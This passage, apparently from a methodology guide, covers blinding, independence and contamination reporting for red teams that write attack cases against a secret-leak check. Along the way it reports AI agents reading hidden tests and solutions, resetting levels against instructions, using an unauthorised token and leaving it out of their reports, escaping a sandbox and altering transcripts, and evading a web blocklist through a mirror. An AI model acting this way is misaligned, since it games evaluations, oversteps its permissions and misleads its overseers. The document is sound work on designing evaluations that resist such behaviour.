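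Qi and colleagues wanted their agents to work in a realistic project without seeing the part under test. They kept the declaration of each function that implemented the required behaviour but replaced its body with a placeholder. An agent could read the rest of the project, run commands and try its own tests in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. Any test that called a hidden function stopped with an "implementation hidden" error. The custodian of the example check could supply a similar placeholder that accepts an email, confirms that its format is right and always returns the same message.

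Rehan's barrier works in the opposite direction, protecting the tests from the builder, a model that rewrites an agent's prompt until the visible tests pass. The builder works in an isolated container that can use only the storage attached to it. The hidden tests are on a separate volume that the software never attaches to that container. The visible tests are in the container, but the builder cannot edit them. After the builder finishes, the hidden tests run in a different container. A sealed set of attack cases could use the same arrangement.

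The simplest barrier is to write the tests before the defence exists. In Al Mamun and Uddin's system, a testing agent finishes its tests and the software freezes them before the coding agent writes any code. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BackendForge*, used the same order for a benchmark of web services, where a test agent wrote tests from a specification before a reference program existed. The risk is then that the builders will see the attack cases, which have to stay hidden until building is finished. Al Mamun and Uddin deliberately send the coding agent details of failed tests so that it can repair its code. This suits their aim of producing better code, but those tests can no longer measure how the code handles unfamiliar attacks.

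Guo and colleagues also removed some of the blinding in a later stage, where the test agent could study the reference program and propose tests to break it. This added 640 tests to the original 7,250, and the success rate of the best-performing model, GPT-5.5, fell from 55.4% of tasks to 28.6%. Access to the program evidently helped the agent find hard tests. But the drop isn't a fair measure of how much that access helped, because this stage kept only tests that the reference program had failed, and a model failed a task if it failed a single test.

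Blinding can also be partial. Tufano, McClure and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts*, studied whether agents could write tests that catch real bugs from Google's software. They gave each agent the corrected source code, but deleted the existing tests and withheld the bug report, the message describing the fix, and the comparison between old and new code. This stopped the agents from working backwards from a known bug. The agents would still be exposed authors by the standards of a firewalled red team, because they could read the program.

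To keep a file hidden from an agent, a benchmark's designers must make sure the agent cannot reach it. Shao and colleagues describe a run on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, in which an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had to repair a fault in Ansible, a tool for managing servers. The designers had left the tests out of the task description, but both the tests and the correct solution were in the agent's container, in a readable copy of the project under the temporary directory. The agent extracted the test file and ran it. It then confirmed that its changed files were identical, byte for byte, to the official solution, so the run measured copying rather than the ability to repair the fault.

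This run shows that an agent may search well beyond the directory it has been working in. It doesn't show how common the problem is, because it came from a group the researchers had selected for looking suspicious. An attack author with the same habits would find a pattern list just as easily.

A simpler alternative is to ask authors in the brief not to look at the defence. Rodionov's experiments included both a rule enforced by software and a rule that relied on instructions alone. The game server rejected any attempt to start a second copy of a game, which would have given agents unscored practice. Only the written instructions forbade agents from resetting a level themselves, and they sometimes did so anyway. Rodionov does not report how often, and these agents were trying to win a game, which gave them a reason to reset that an attack author might lack. Still, an instruction works only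 if the model follows it every time, and it also reveals to the author that there is something to find.

Barriers also have gaps. After running their agents, Qi and colleagues checked the records for access to files derived from the reference tests and, under a rule they had fixed beforehand, repeated the affected runs in a stricter sandbox. Rodionov describes the game controls as engineering measures, not a security proof, and notes that an agent might still try to change its configuration to restore web search. A custodian can look for gaps before the real test by starting a session under the authors' exact restrictions and asking it to find out everything it can about the check. The custodian should discard that session and keep an access log during the real one.

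### Barriers between people

People are harder to isolate than model sessions because a custodian can replace a session that has seen the pattern list, but a colleague who has seen it will remember it. People who work together also share chat channels and code repositories, and they talk at lunch.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at the UK AI Security Institute in which a red team of three or four people prepared five language models, some of which hid part of their ability during tests. A blue team of similar size had to work out which ones, without knowing the models' identities or how the red team had trained them. The models correspond to a firewalled red team's attack cases and the blue team to the defence, so this barrier corresponds to the one that keeps attack cases from the defence's builders.

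A referee enforced the rules on both sides and judged the blue team's predictions and evidence. Before the main game, the teams played a trial round to test the handover of the models and look for gaps in the information barriers. The red team made only a token effort to win that round. A small team testing an email check could rehearse in the same way with a throwaway check and ten cases, following each file and message from one side to the other.

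The main game had two phases with the same five models. In the first, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours and classified one of the five correctly. It missed one of the models that hid their ability and wrongly accused all three that did not. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours, was allowed to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Under the referee's rules, the blue team did not learn its first-phase results until the second phase was over. Otherwise it would have started the second phase knowing most of the answers.

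The exercise had no unblinded team for comparison, so it cannot show how much the blinding lowered the score. After the game, both teams worked together with full knowledge of the models and found several methods that looked promising. Taylor and colleagues warn that this is not strong evidence that the blue team could have won. They also decline to estimate how often such detection would work, because the exercise had only one blue team and few models.

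Human teams also need a rule that requires people to disclose exposure. Anyone who sees withheld material, however briefly, should tell the custodian or referee what they saw and when, and should not describe it to the other authors. The custodian then marks that person's later cases as exposed. The rule should treat an accidental glimpse as routine, because an author who expects blame for opening the wrong folder has a good reason to keep quiet, and the custodian may have no other way to find out.

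### Why the author should not be the judge

An author knows what each attack case was supposed to do, and so may overlook mistakes in it. For example, someone who has hidden a password in the first letters of twelve sentences may not notice that one letter is wrong. A separate scorer has only what the recipient would have. In the running example, the scorer could give each email, without the recorded secret, to a person or a new model session and ask them to rebuild the credential. If the result matches the record character for character, the case is valid. A failed attempt needs a second look, because the reader might have missed the trick.

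Automatic comparison would be better still where it works. Rehan plants recognisable fake data, such as an invented social security number, in the records that an agent can read, then searches the agent's replies for it, so no judge has to interpret them. But a plain search finds only exact copies and would miss a password spelled out in words. The scorer needs the rebuilding step for such cases.

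The author's misunderstandings are another reason. An author who wrongly thinks that a customer number counts as a secret will write a case based on that belief and then approve it. Guo and colleagues used a separate review agent to catch errors like this. It compared each proposed test with the public specification and rejected any that depended on a guess. For example, if a web service is asked to delete a missing item, it might reasonably return an error or treat the item as already deleted. If the specification didn't define which response was correct, a test that required one of them was invalid. A scorer can apply the same standard to attack cases, with the brief as the specification.

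Scoring also reveals how the check behaves. A scorer learns which of the 100 cases got through, and an author who knew that would know roughly where the check is weak and could not write fresh cases for the next version. Builders are already ruled out as scorers, so the scorer has to be a person or session that neither writes cases nor builds the check.

The same reasoning applies to tests that guide repairs. Al Mamun and Uddin's coding agent revises its program in response to the testing agent's results, but their published success rates come from separate tests that another research group wrote. The coding agent never receives the results of those tests. A company that wants its authors to help improve the check can likewise use one group's cases for repairs and keep another group's cases sealed for scoring.

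## Is a fresh session of a language model an independent author?

A new session starts without the old conversation or any files the model read during it. If the barriers in the previous section hold, the author has no specific information about the check beyond what is in the brief. However, every session runs the same model with the same weights, the numbers produced by training that determine its responses, so each has the same knowledge from training and the same habits of attack writing.

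Models choose their words partly at random, so five sessions given the same brief will write different emails. The emails may still rely on the same few tricks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which one model's code varied less than the code it had trained on. Changing the prompt or the amount of randomness did not fix this.

This causes two problems for a firewalled red team. An attack that no session produces never enters the test, so nobody learns whether the check stops it. And if all five sessions tend to produce the same tricks, 100 attack cases reveal less than 100 separate ideas would. The first problem gets worse if a coding assistant running the same model wrote the check, because the sessions are then likely to miss the same attacks that the assistant failed to consider.

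### A defence that the author met in training

If the builders copied the patterns in the outgoing-message check from a public secret scanner, the author model may have trained on the scanner's rules, its tests and its users' complaints about missed keys. Starting a new session doesn't remove what the model learned in training. Like an author who has read the builders' old tests, the model may imitate what it has seen or avoid it, so the miss rate could rise or fall.

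The custodian can look for this exposure by asking a throwaway session to write down the check's rules from memory. If the session reproduces an unusual threshold or a long exact pattern, the model was almost certainly trained on the rules. A wrong answer is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because training can influence what a model writes even when the model can't recite the source. Any recent model has learned that secret scanners look for key prefixes and random-looking strings, but this general knowledge matters less because most attackers know it too.

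The safest choice is a check that has never been public or was written after the author model's training data ends. Attack cases need similar care. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) withholds its exact prompts and attack methods, partly because publishing them makes it harder to establish that a tested model did not train on them.

### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

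Engineers faced the question of independence with human authors in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voting system runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. This makes a system far more reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

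The researchers gave 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Students sent questions by email, and if a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, everyone got the answer. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests.

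The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed just under 1% of the tests. If version $i$ fails a share $p_i$ of the tests and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two versions fail the same test is

$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1-p_j)$$

The published failure counts imply about 127 such tests in a million. The actual number was 1,255, roughly ten times as many, and eight versions failed together on two of them. Knight and Leveson calculated that the total was 100.51 standard deviations above the expected number. Recalculating from their table gives about 100.2, which is close enough to confirm their figure.

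Versions written at different universities still failed the same tests. Version 7, from Virginia, failed 71 tests, and two of the Irvine versions each failed all 71 of them. If the versions failed independently, Version 7 would be unlikely to share even one failure with either Irvine version.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false at limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had revised after problems in an earlier experiment.

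The experiment used one small program, and some proponents of N-version programming criticised the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about the experiment.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI authors. They gave the original specification to five coding-agent systems, which ran 23 models in total, and asked for the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million further tests, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115.

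Twenty-one of these versions failed at least once. They form 158 pairs whose members came from different agent systems, and in 87 of those pairs both versions failed exactly the same tests. The main cause was a geometric shortcut. Many versions computed the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. (Ron and colleagues put the number of 1986 versions with failures at 24, but the original table shows 21.)

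The excess was smaller than in 1986, at 3.7 times the expected number, but that doesn't mean the agents were more independent than the students. The ratio depends on which versions are in the pool, and among the Python versions alone it was 17.5. The specification had also been public for decades, so some of the models may have been trained on it.

### Why separate authors overlook the same attacks

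Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee, whose theory Ron and colleagues cite, showed that having authors work separately does not guarantee independent failures.

Pick an attack at random from everything the check might face, and let $\theta$ be the chance that an author overlooks it. This is low for obvious attacks and high for obscure ones. Its average over all attacks is $p$. Two authors who work separately both overlook a particular attack with probability $\theta \times \theta$. Since the variance of $\theta$ is $E[\theta^2] - p^2$, averaging over all attacks gives

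$$P(\text{both overlook it}) = E[\theta^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

If two authors each overlook an attack with average probability $p$, independence would imply that both overlook it with probability $p^2$. This is correct only if every attack is equally easy to overlook. Any variation in difficulty makes it more likely that both will overlook the same attack.

Suppose half of all attacks have $\theta = 0.02$ and half have $\theta = 0.18$. Then $p = 0.10$, and independence predicts that two authors will both overlook 1% of attacks. The actual figure is

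$$\frac{0.02^2 + 0.18^2}{2} = 0.0164$$

or 1.64%. The gap widens with more authors. For five, independence predicts that all of them will overlook one attack in 100,000, while this example gives about nine.

The calculation treats authors as random draws from one population. Sessions of one model probably vary less than people do, so $\theta$ may be more extreme, meaning that the model almost always or almost never produces a given attack. In the limiting case, every session misses the same 10% of attacks and produces all the others. Then $p$ is still 0.10, but a second session adds no attacks that the first missed.

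The formula also applies when the builder and the author come from the same population. The joint probability is then the chance that an attack is missing from both the check and the test.

### How often models share mistakes

Most measurements of shared mistakes use multiple-choice questions, so they are only indirect evidence about attack writing. Kim and colleagues compared 349 models on 12,032 questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If models picked wrong answers at random, the rates would be 13% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models also agreed more often than weak ones, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which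 have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

Some questions have a tempting wrong answer that might fool people too. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allowed for this by using other models' mistakes to estimate how tempting each answer was. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs of models still shared more errors than expected.

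They also measured how much shared structure a compression program could find in two models' answers to open-ended prompts. Excess shared errors averaged 0.17 for the pairs with the most shared structure and 0.09 for those with the least, on a scale where zero is chance and one is the maximum. Similarity in meaning alone made almost no difference. A custodian could use the compression measure to choose a second author model, though its association with shared errors was modest.

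*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even stronger agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. That last figure is more relevant to a red team, because only one author has to think of an attack for it to enter the test. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, but shared errors evidently harm a majority vote more than they harm a pool of ideas.

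### What 100 cases are worth

Clustering also makes the measured miss rate less precise. Cases from one session may use similar tricks, so if the check misses one, it is more likely to miss the others. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the results of two cases from the same session, $m$ the number of cases per session and $n$ the total. The variance of the miss rate is then $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what it would be for unrelated cases, and the set is worth only

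$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

unrelated cases. With 100 cases from five sessions and a correlation of 0.1, that is $100 / (1 + 19 \times 0.1)$, or about 34.

Longer sessions hardly help. At the same correlation, five sessions of a thousand cases each would be worth fewer than 50 independent cases, while twenty sessions of five cases each would be worth 71. But a session that can see its earlier cases can avoid repeating them, as the brief asks. A hundred sessions writing one case each cannot see each other's cases, so many might choose the same obvious trick. The formula would wrongly count these as 100 unrelated cases because it ignores correlation between sessions.

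*Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (Karunanithi, 2026) gives some evidence of such correlation. Fifteen models each wrote rules for where data from an AI agent's 19 sensitive tools may go, such as whether the contents of a database may be sent out by email. Each model wrote its rules in separate requests, without seeing its other answers. These are rules for a defence, so the comparison with attack cases is only an analogy.

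The mistakes still clustered by model when the request included the organisation's policy. The number of overly permissive rules ranged from 0 to 17 per model. The variance was 9.16 times what independent mistakes would produce, which implies a correlation of $(9.16 - 1)/(19 - 1)$, or about 0.45.

Karunanithi used this to estimate the risk of at least one hole in a catalogue of 200 tools, 60 of them sensitive. The risk was the same as for about five independent decisions (95% interval 3.4 to 9.2), or about eight without the policy.

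Much of the clustering reflects differences in skill. When given the policy, the three frontier models wrote no overly permissive rules for these tools, while several small models got most of theirs wrong. Mistakes might cluster less among authors of similar ability, although the twelve small models alone gave an estimate of 6.5. These figures are too specific to apply to attack cases, but they show that separate requests to one model can produce related mistakes. All five sessions in the running example use one model, so the results cannot show how another model's cases would have fared.

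### Models that wrote attacks and took the test

MLCommons, an industry consortium, tests how well models resist known jailbreak techniques. Some of these techniques query a model repeatedly to find a prompt that works on it. Maple and colleagues exclude from the test any model that helped create the attacks or choose their settings, because attacks tuned on a model could put it at an unfair disadvantage.

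The rule failed once, when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated the prompts for one attack and was also, under a slightly different name, one of the eight models under test. The team discovered this after collecting the responses, kept both the model and the attack, and disclosed the overlap. The attack accounts for about one-eleventh of the model's results under attack. If the model's unsafe-response rate is $R$, removing the attack could lower it by at most $(1-R)/10$, for example from 30% to 23%. Maple and colleagues report that this would not change the model's grade.

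That calculation covers only the attack Qwen helped write. The team had also used Qwen as one of three models for choosing attack settings, so other attacks may have been tuned on it. For the next version, they plan to compare candidates with a recorded list before testing. They will match by checkpoint (the saved weights), because a provider may offer the same weights under another name.

In a firewalled red team, nobody tunes the attacks on the check, so the bias may run the other way. If the guard and the author are the same model, an attack the guard would miss may never occur to the author, which would make the test too easy. Using related models can also bias the scoring. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, especially ones from their own company, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. The custodian should record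 the checkpoint behind the builder's coding assistant, the guard, the authors and the scorer, and preferably use different model families for building, attacking and scoring.

### Another model, people or a different brief

A second model family helps most if it finds different attacks easy to overlook. For authors of types A and B, the chance that both overlook an attack is

$$P(\text{both overlook it}) = p_A p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

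If B were good at exactly the attacks A tends to overlook, and vice versa, the chance that both miss an attack in the earlier example would be $0.02 \times 0.18$, or 0.36%, which is lower than if their misses were independent. The measurements above suggest that real models usually share weaknesses, so the gain will be smaller.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared mixing models with varying prompts. They had twelve models solve 224 programming problems, simulated majority votes among sets of five solutions, and calculated how much of the reliability gain expected from independent failures appeared. Sets from one model achieved 24% of it, and sets from at least two models achieved 44%. Varying the prompting style made little difference. Sets using one style achieved 42% and sets mixing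 styles achieved 44%, even though one of the styles asked for unconventional solutions. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, which is discouraging for attack writing because it depends on unusual inputs.

These prompts changed how the models approached a problem but not the problem itself. Briefs could also vary the problem, giving one session a customer complaint, another an invoice dispute and a third a software fault report. This might spread the cases over more situations, but it is less likely to produce a trick the model would never generate on its own. If the custodian lists tricks in the brief, the custodian's blind spots will affect the test.

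There is some evidence that people's mistakes are more varied than language models'. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that forecasting errors from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human range comes from other research, so the comparison is rough. Leaked answers don't explain the result, since the correlation was 0.78 without questions that the models might have seen in training. Kim and colleagues also cite a study of creative tasks in which models' responses resembled each other much more than people's did.

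Human authors are slower and more expensive than a language model, and they share blind spots too, as the 1986 students did. They may also ask a language model to write their cases, so the custodian needs to forbid this or at least record it.

For the outgoing-message check, the custodian could keep two of the five sessions, replace two with sessions from another model family, and have a person write the last 20 cases. The report should list the miss rate for each group and any holes that only one group found. If the person finds three holes that every session missed, the models probably share a blind spot. Even if the person finds none, all three groups may have overlooked the same attacks.

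## How can contamination be detected and reported?

Asking an author what they saw is the easiest way to find out. When a session or a person finishes writing attack cases, the custodian asks for a list of every file they opened, every web page they visited and anything else they learned about the check. The custodian then compares this list with the access log, which the author cannot edit.

Suppose session 3 in the running example lists only the brief, but the log shows that it opened an old copy of the pattern list before writing its first case. All 20 of its cases are exposed, even though its own list omits that file. The custodian also needs to investigate any entry that appears only on the author's list. Either the log has a gap or the author is mistaken. A language model, for example, may have made up a file name. The status of the author's cases is unknown until the custodian finds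 out which explanation is right.

The list matters more for human authors, because no software records a glance at a colleague's screen. They should be required to disclose such exposure, under a rule like the one described for the auditing game.

### Agents' reports compared with the records

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* compared four coding agents' final messages with hidden tests and request logs that the agents could not alter. This experiment gives some idea of how far to trust a model's account of itself, although it covers reports of work and not lists of files.

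In 209 steps of the main part of the experiment, the agents claimed to have completed the task. In 11 of these, fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. All 11 came from Codex CLI when it worked with a one-page file of coding rules. It had taken one rule to mean that requests needed an extra header, which the hidden tests never sent. Its own tests passed, so it was accurate about what it had run but wrong that the task was complete. An author's list can fail in the same way. For example, the author may report opening only the brief in a session where the software had already loaded a file of project notes.

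Omissions are a bigger worry. In nine runs from another part of the experiment, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model found and used an access token that it had not been given for the job. Its final message didn't mention this in three of them. The 95% interval for the share of omissions is wide, from 12% to 65%. A direct request for a list might get a fuller answer than a closing message does, but a custodian still can't rely on the list alone.

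The same researcher also had to deal with contaminated scoring, because 21 messages named the rules file. Seventeen came from runs with the rules file and four from runs with a neutral file of similar length. The researcher kept all 21 in the published worksheet and labelled them "not blind". Three other messages mentioned only "repository rules" or "repository instructions", and the researcher later conceded that these weren't really blind either. A label that depends on one telltale word will miss hints like these.

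### What an access log misses

Access logs can be wrong as well. Claude Code, another of the four agents, puts a project's rules file into the model's context without recording a tool call. The transcripts showed it opening the file in 23 of 60 steps, but it was rereading text it already had. The software that analysed Codex CLI's transcripts had the opposite fault and marked the file as read in every step, including 36 in which the file did not exist.

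The researcher also searched every transcript for the locations of the hidden tests and other protected files. Six of 807 steps matched, but the agent had not read a protected file in any of them. Three matches were tests that the agent had named itself. In the other three, an agent had listed the programs running on the machine, which revealed part of the experiment's design, including that a filter blocked forbidden requests. A log of opened files would not have shown this, because the agent learned it without opening a file.

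A file log also misses text that reaches a session through its prompt. If a builder pastes in half the pattern list, or a coordinating agent adds a summary of it, the log doesn't record it. The log can overstate exposure too, because a search command may open every file in a folder and print a single line from one of them.

For model sessions, the custodian should therefore save both the file log and the complete text the model receives, from the brief to the output of each command. The saved text includes pasted text and automatically loaded notes, and shows which lines of a file reached the model. It won't show what the model learned in training or anything the provider adds on its own servers.

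Both records should be kept on a machine that the author cannot reach. Angulo and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which models taking a test of hacking ability broke out of their isolated environment, and an investigation found that the transcripts had been altered. The models were running with deliberately relaxed safety settings, so the incident doesn't show how often this happens. It is still a reason to monitor the environment's boundary separately, as Angulo and colleagues' disclosure form requires, instead of relying on a transcript from inside the environment.

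### Marker strings, file hashes and shared text

A marker string, often called a canary string, is a unique piece of random text that the custodian plants in a withheld file. For the outgoing-message check, the custodian could put a different marker in each of the pattern list, the source code and the old tests, inside comments that don't affect how the check works. After the authors finish, the custodian searches their sessions' saved input and their attack cases for the markers. A match identifies the file and almost certainly means that some of its text reached the author. Long files need several markers, because a session may read only the first 40 lines.

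Finding no markers proves much less than finding one, because the pattern list can leak without its marker, as when a coordinator summarises it or a builder describes it in conversation. Markers also have to be in place before the leak. They can reveal contamination in a model's training if the model completes a marker when given its first half.

To find exact copies, the custodian hashes every withheld file and compares the results with the hashes of everything in the authors' directories, including downloads. Hashes can also confirm that each session started under the intended conditions. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a kit for testing small coding agents that starts a run only if the software image, code, settings and model files still match eight recorded hashes. However, a matching hash doesn't show whether anyone read the file, and adding one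 space to a copy changes its hash, so the comparison misses it.

Comparing the text of the attack cases with the withheld material can find copies that hashes miss. Some shared word sequences will be stock phrases, as they were in the study of legal contracts. The custodian therefore needs a baseline, such as the number of matches in cases written by people who could not have seen the material.

This method is weak against rewording. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on reworded test items raised a fairly small model's score to GPT-4's level, and filters that look for shared text did not catch the reworded items. Searches for particular phrases have the same weakness. In the four-agent experiment, automatic phrase matching found only seven of the 28 messages in which an agent had asked for confirmation before a destructive action. Many of the others used the phrase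 "decision needed from a person", which the search pattern did not cover.

Translation can also hide a copy. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) searched the training data of their own guard model for items from the tests they had used to score it. At least 27.1% of a Russian set of prompt injections overlapped with the training data. Three public test sets also overlapped: 21.3% of the prompts in Aegis-2.0, 10.0% of the attacks in S-Eval and 3.2% of ToxicChat. The English set of prompt injections had little measured overlap, but it consists of the same 4,417 attacks as the Russian set. The search compared texts only within one language, so Oblakov and colleagues warn that the low figure does not show that the English set is independent.

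### Can the authors guess how the check works?

Clinical trials offer a different kind of test. Patients in a blinded trial are not supposed to know whether they are receiving the drug or a placebo, so researchers sometimes ask them to guess. Bang's blinding index summarises the answers for one group of patients:

$$\text{blinding index} = \frac{\text{right guesses} - \text{wrong guesses}}{\text{everyone asked, including the unsure}}$$

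The index is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, −1 if everyone guesses wrongly and about 0 if people are guessing at random.

A custodian could adapt this by showing authors two descriptions of the check, one true and one false, and asking which is right. For the outgoing-message check, the true description would mention known patterns and random-looking strings, and the false one could describe a language model that reads the whole email. If 20 authors answer and 12 are right, 4 are wrong and 4 are unsure, the index is

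$$\frac{12 - 4}{20} = 0.4$$

With only 20 authors this is imprecise. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 + 0.2 - 0.4^2}{20}} \approx 0.18$$

which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.75.

An index of zero indicates random guessing only when there are two equally plausible descriptions. If there were four, and the 16 authors who committed to an answer were guessing, about 4 would be right and 12 wrong, for an index of −0.4. An open question such as "How do you think the check works?" has no obvious chance level.

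A high index also doesn't prove that anything leaked. Many people would guess that a secret scanner looks for patterns, just as a patient may recognise a drug by its side effects. The custodian can ask the same question of people who have read only the brief and could not have seen the check. If they also score 0.4, the authors probably worked out the answer themselves. An index near zero doesn't rule out a leak either, since an author may have seen one old test without learning the mechanism.

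The custodian should ask only after sealing the attack cases, because being asked encourages authors to think about the mechanism. The test suits people better than model sessions, because guesses from twenty sessions of one model are likely to be similar, and the interval above would then be much too narrow.

### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no contamination may have had little chance of finding any. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, study this problem for models that may have trained on test items. They consider a detector that gives each item a score, and let $e$ be the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations of the unseen ones. If the detector examines $m$ items and raises a false alarm 5% of the time, the smallest share of seen items that it has an 80% chance of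 detecting is approximately

$$\alpha_{\min} \approx \frac{2.486}{e\sqrt{m}}$$

The same reasoning applies, by rough analogy, to 100 attack cases. A custodian could estimate $e$ by showing the pattern list to some throwaway sessions and comparing their cases with those of isolated sessions. If exposure shifts the score by half a standard deviation, $\alpha_{\min}$ is $2.486/(0.5 \times 10)$, or about 50%. If it shifts the score by a full standard deviation, $\alpha_{\min}$ is about 25%. When one session out of five is contaminated, it contributes only 20% of the cases. By the same approximation, the chance of detecting it is about 26% with the smaller shift and 64% with the larger.

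Even these figures are approximate. The formula's recommended sample sizes proved unreliable in all nine experiments that passed Shihab and colleagues' checks on their control data. Cases from one session also resemble one another, so 100 of them contain less information than the formula assumes. Logs and markers are therefore much better evidence than any statistical pattern in the finished attack cases.

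Reading the full record of every run is a more direct way to detect contamination. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on three tasks, with two runs per task, that involved processing millions of items on a small budget. The agents could use the web through a proxy, which recorded their requests and blocked known sources of the answers. A judge model then examined each run's reasoning, tool calls, files and web requests, and marked 59 of the 60 runs as clean and one as contaminated.

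In the contaminated run, the agent was supposed to find a way to recognise text written by language models. The proxy blocked the usual download site, so the agent found a mirror and downloaded a detector trained partly on the test dataset. The agent mentioned this in its closing summary, so this case was easy to catch. The judge was the same model as the agent, GLM 5.3 Flash, and nobody reports how many cases of hidden contamination it would have missed.

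The score would not have shown that the run was contaminated. The contaminated run scored 0.857 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a clean run by Claude Opus 5 scored higher, at 0.925.

A red team needs a stricter definition of "clean" than Sonthalia and colleagues use. Theirs reasonably includes runs in which the agent tried and failed to reach the answers, but it also includes runs in which the agent reached them and the judge was certain that it had not used them. For attack cases, reading the pattern list should by itself count as exposure, because nobody can be certain that it had no influence.

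A custodian can test a judge by mixing in some sessions that deliberately received withheld material and counting how many it catches. Ten out of ten would be encouraging, but the judge could still miss up to 26% of such sessions, because

$$(1 - 0.26)^{10} \approx 0.05$$

The planted sessions also need to cover different routes, including pasted text and summaries. In Nguyen's project, the first version of the isolation software passed all 52 of its scripted escape tests, but the AI agents that built and attacked it still found four serious weaknesses.

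### Reporting exposed cases

Suppose all 100 attack cases in the running example are valid, session 3 read the pattern list before writing anything, and the other four sessions show no sign of exposure. The check then produces these results:

| Attack cases | Missed by the check | Miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| No known exposure | 11 of 80 | 13.75% |
| Exposed | 1 of 20 | 5% |
| All cases | 12 of 100 | 12% |

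The main result should be 13.75%, with the other two rates reported beside it, because only those 80 cases appear to meet the conditions of the test. If the log for one session had failed, its cases would need a fourth row for unknown status, since moving them into the top row would treat a missing record as a clean one.

It is tempting to conclude that seeing the pattern list made session 3's attacks easier to stop. The numbers don't support this. If exposure made no difference and the 12 misses fell at random among the 100 cases, the chance that session 3 would have at most one of them is

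$$\frac{\binom{80}{12} + 20\binom{80}{11}}{\binom{100}{12}} \approx 0.26$$

Cases from the same session tend to succeed or fail together, so the difference is even weaker evidence. Another exposed session might have targeted a gap in the patterns and got all 20 emails past the check.

Deleting the exposed cases without saying so would make 13.75% look like the result of a test with no leaks. A reader who knows that one session in five found the pattern list has good reason to question how well the others were isolated. Deletion also discards useful evidence, since the email that got past the check reveals a real hole regardless of who wrote it. The rule for exclusions must be fixed in advance, because a custodian who decides after seeing the results can choose between 12% and 13.75%.

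Replacing contaminated work is sometimes better than separating it. Sonthalia and colleagues added the missing source to the proxy's blocklist, repeated the run and used the new result in their main figures. They also published the original run's score and explained what had happened. A custodian who discovers a leak before scoring can likewise start a fresh session with the same brief to restore the planned number of unexposed cases. The exposed cases stay in the record with their label.

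Oblakov and colleagues used labels in their main comparison. They left the affected scores in the table, marked them, and rescored their own guard with an adjustment for the overlap. They also marked a competitor whose training data overlapped with one of the tests. On the Russian prompt injections, their guard missed only four of 4,417 attacks. With at least 27.1% of the set in the training data, at most 3,220 attacks were unfamiliar, so if all four misses were among those, the miss rate on them would be at least

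$$\frac{4}{3220} \approx 0.12\%$$

That is hardly different from the 0.09% for the whole set. But if the search had overlooked many reworded copies and only 10% of the attacks were new, the same four misses would mean a rate of about 0.9%. Publishing the counts lets readers make this sort of calculation themselves.

### How often evaluators disclose contamination

Reports this detailed seem to be rare. In an audit by Angulo and colleagues, two outside coders examined documents that report the abilities of AI systems, including developers' system cards, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations. Of the 41 documents selected, 38 stayed in the analysis. For each one, the coders took the first capability score in the main text and looked for information about contamination.

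Only 5% of the documents fully addressed whether the test items were in the model's training data, although 21% at least mentioned it. The audit also covered contamination during the run, which was possible in 21 documents because the model could access outside information. Of these, one (5%) fully addressed it and 38% mentioned it.

No document covered all five types of contamination in the audit. The five types are direct exposure to the test items, answers found during the run, training on the sources from which the items were written, training on events that later settled the answers, and training on so many similar items that the model can rely on a familiar pattern.

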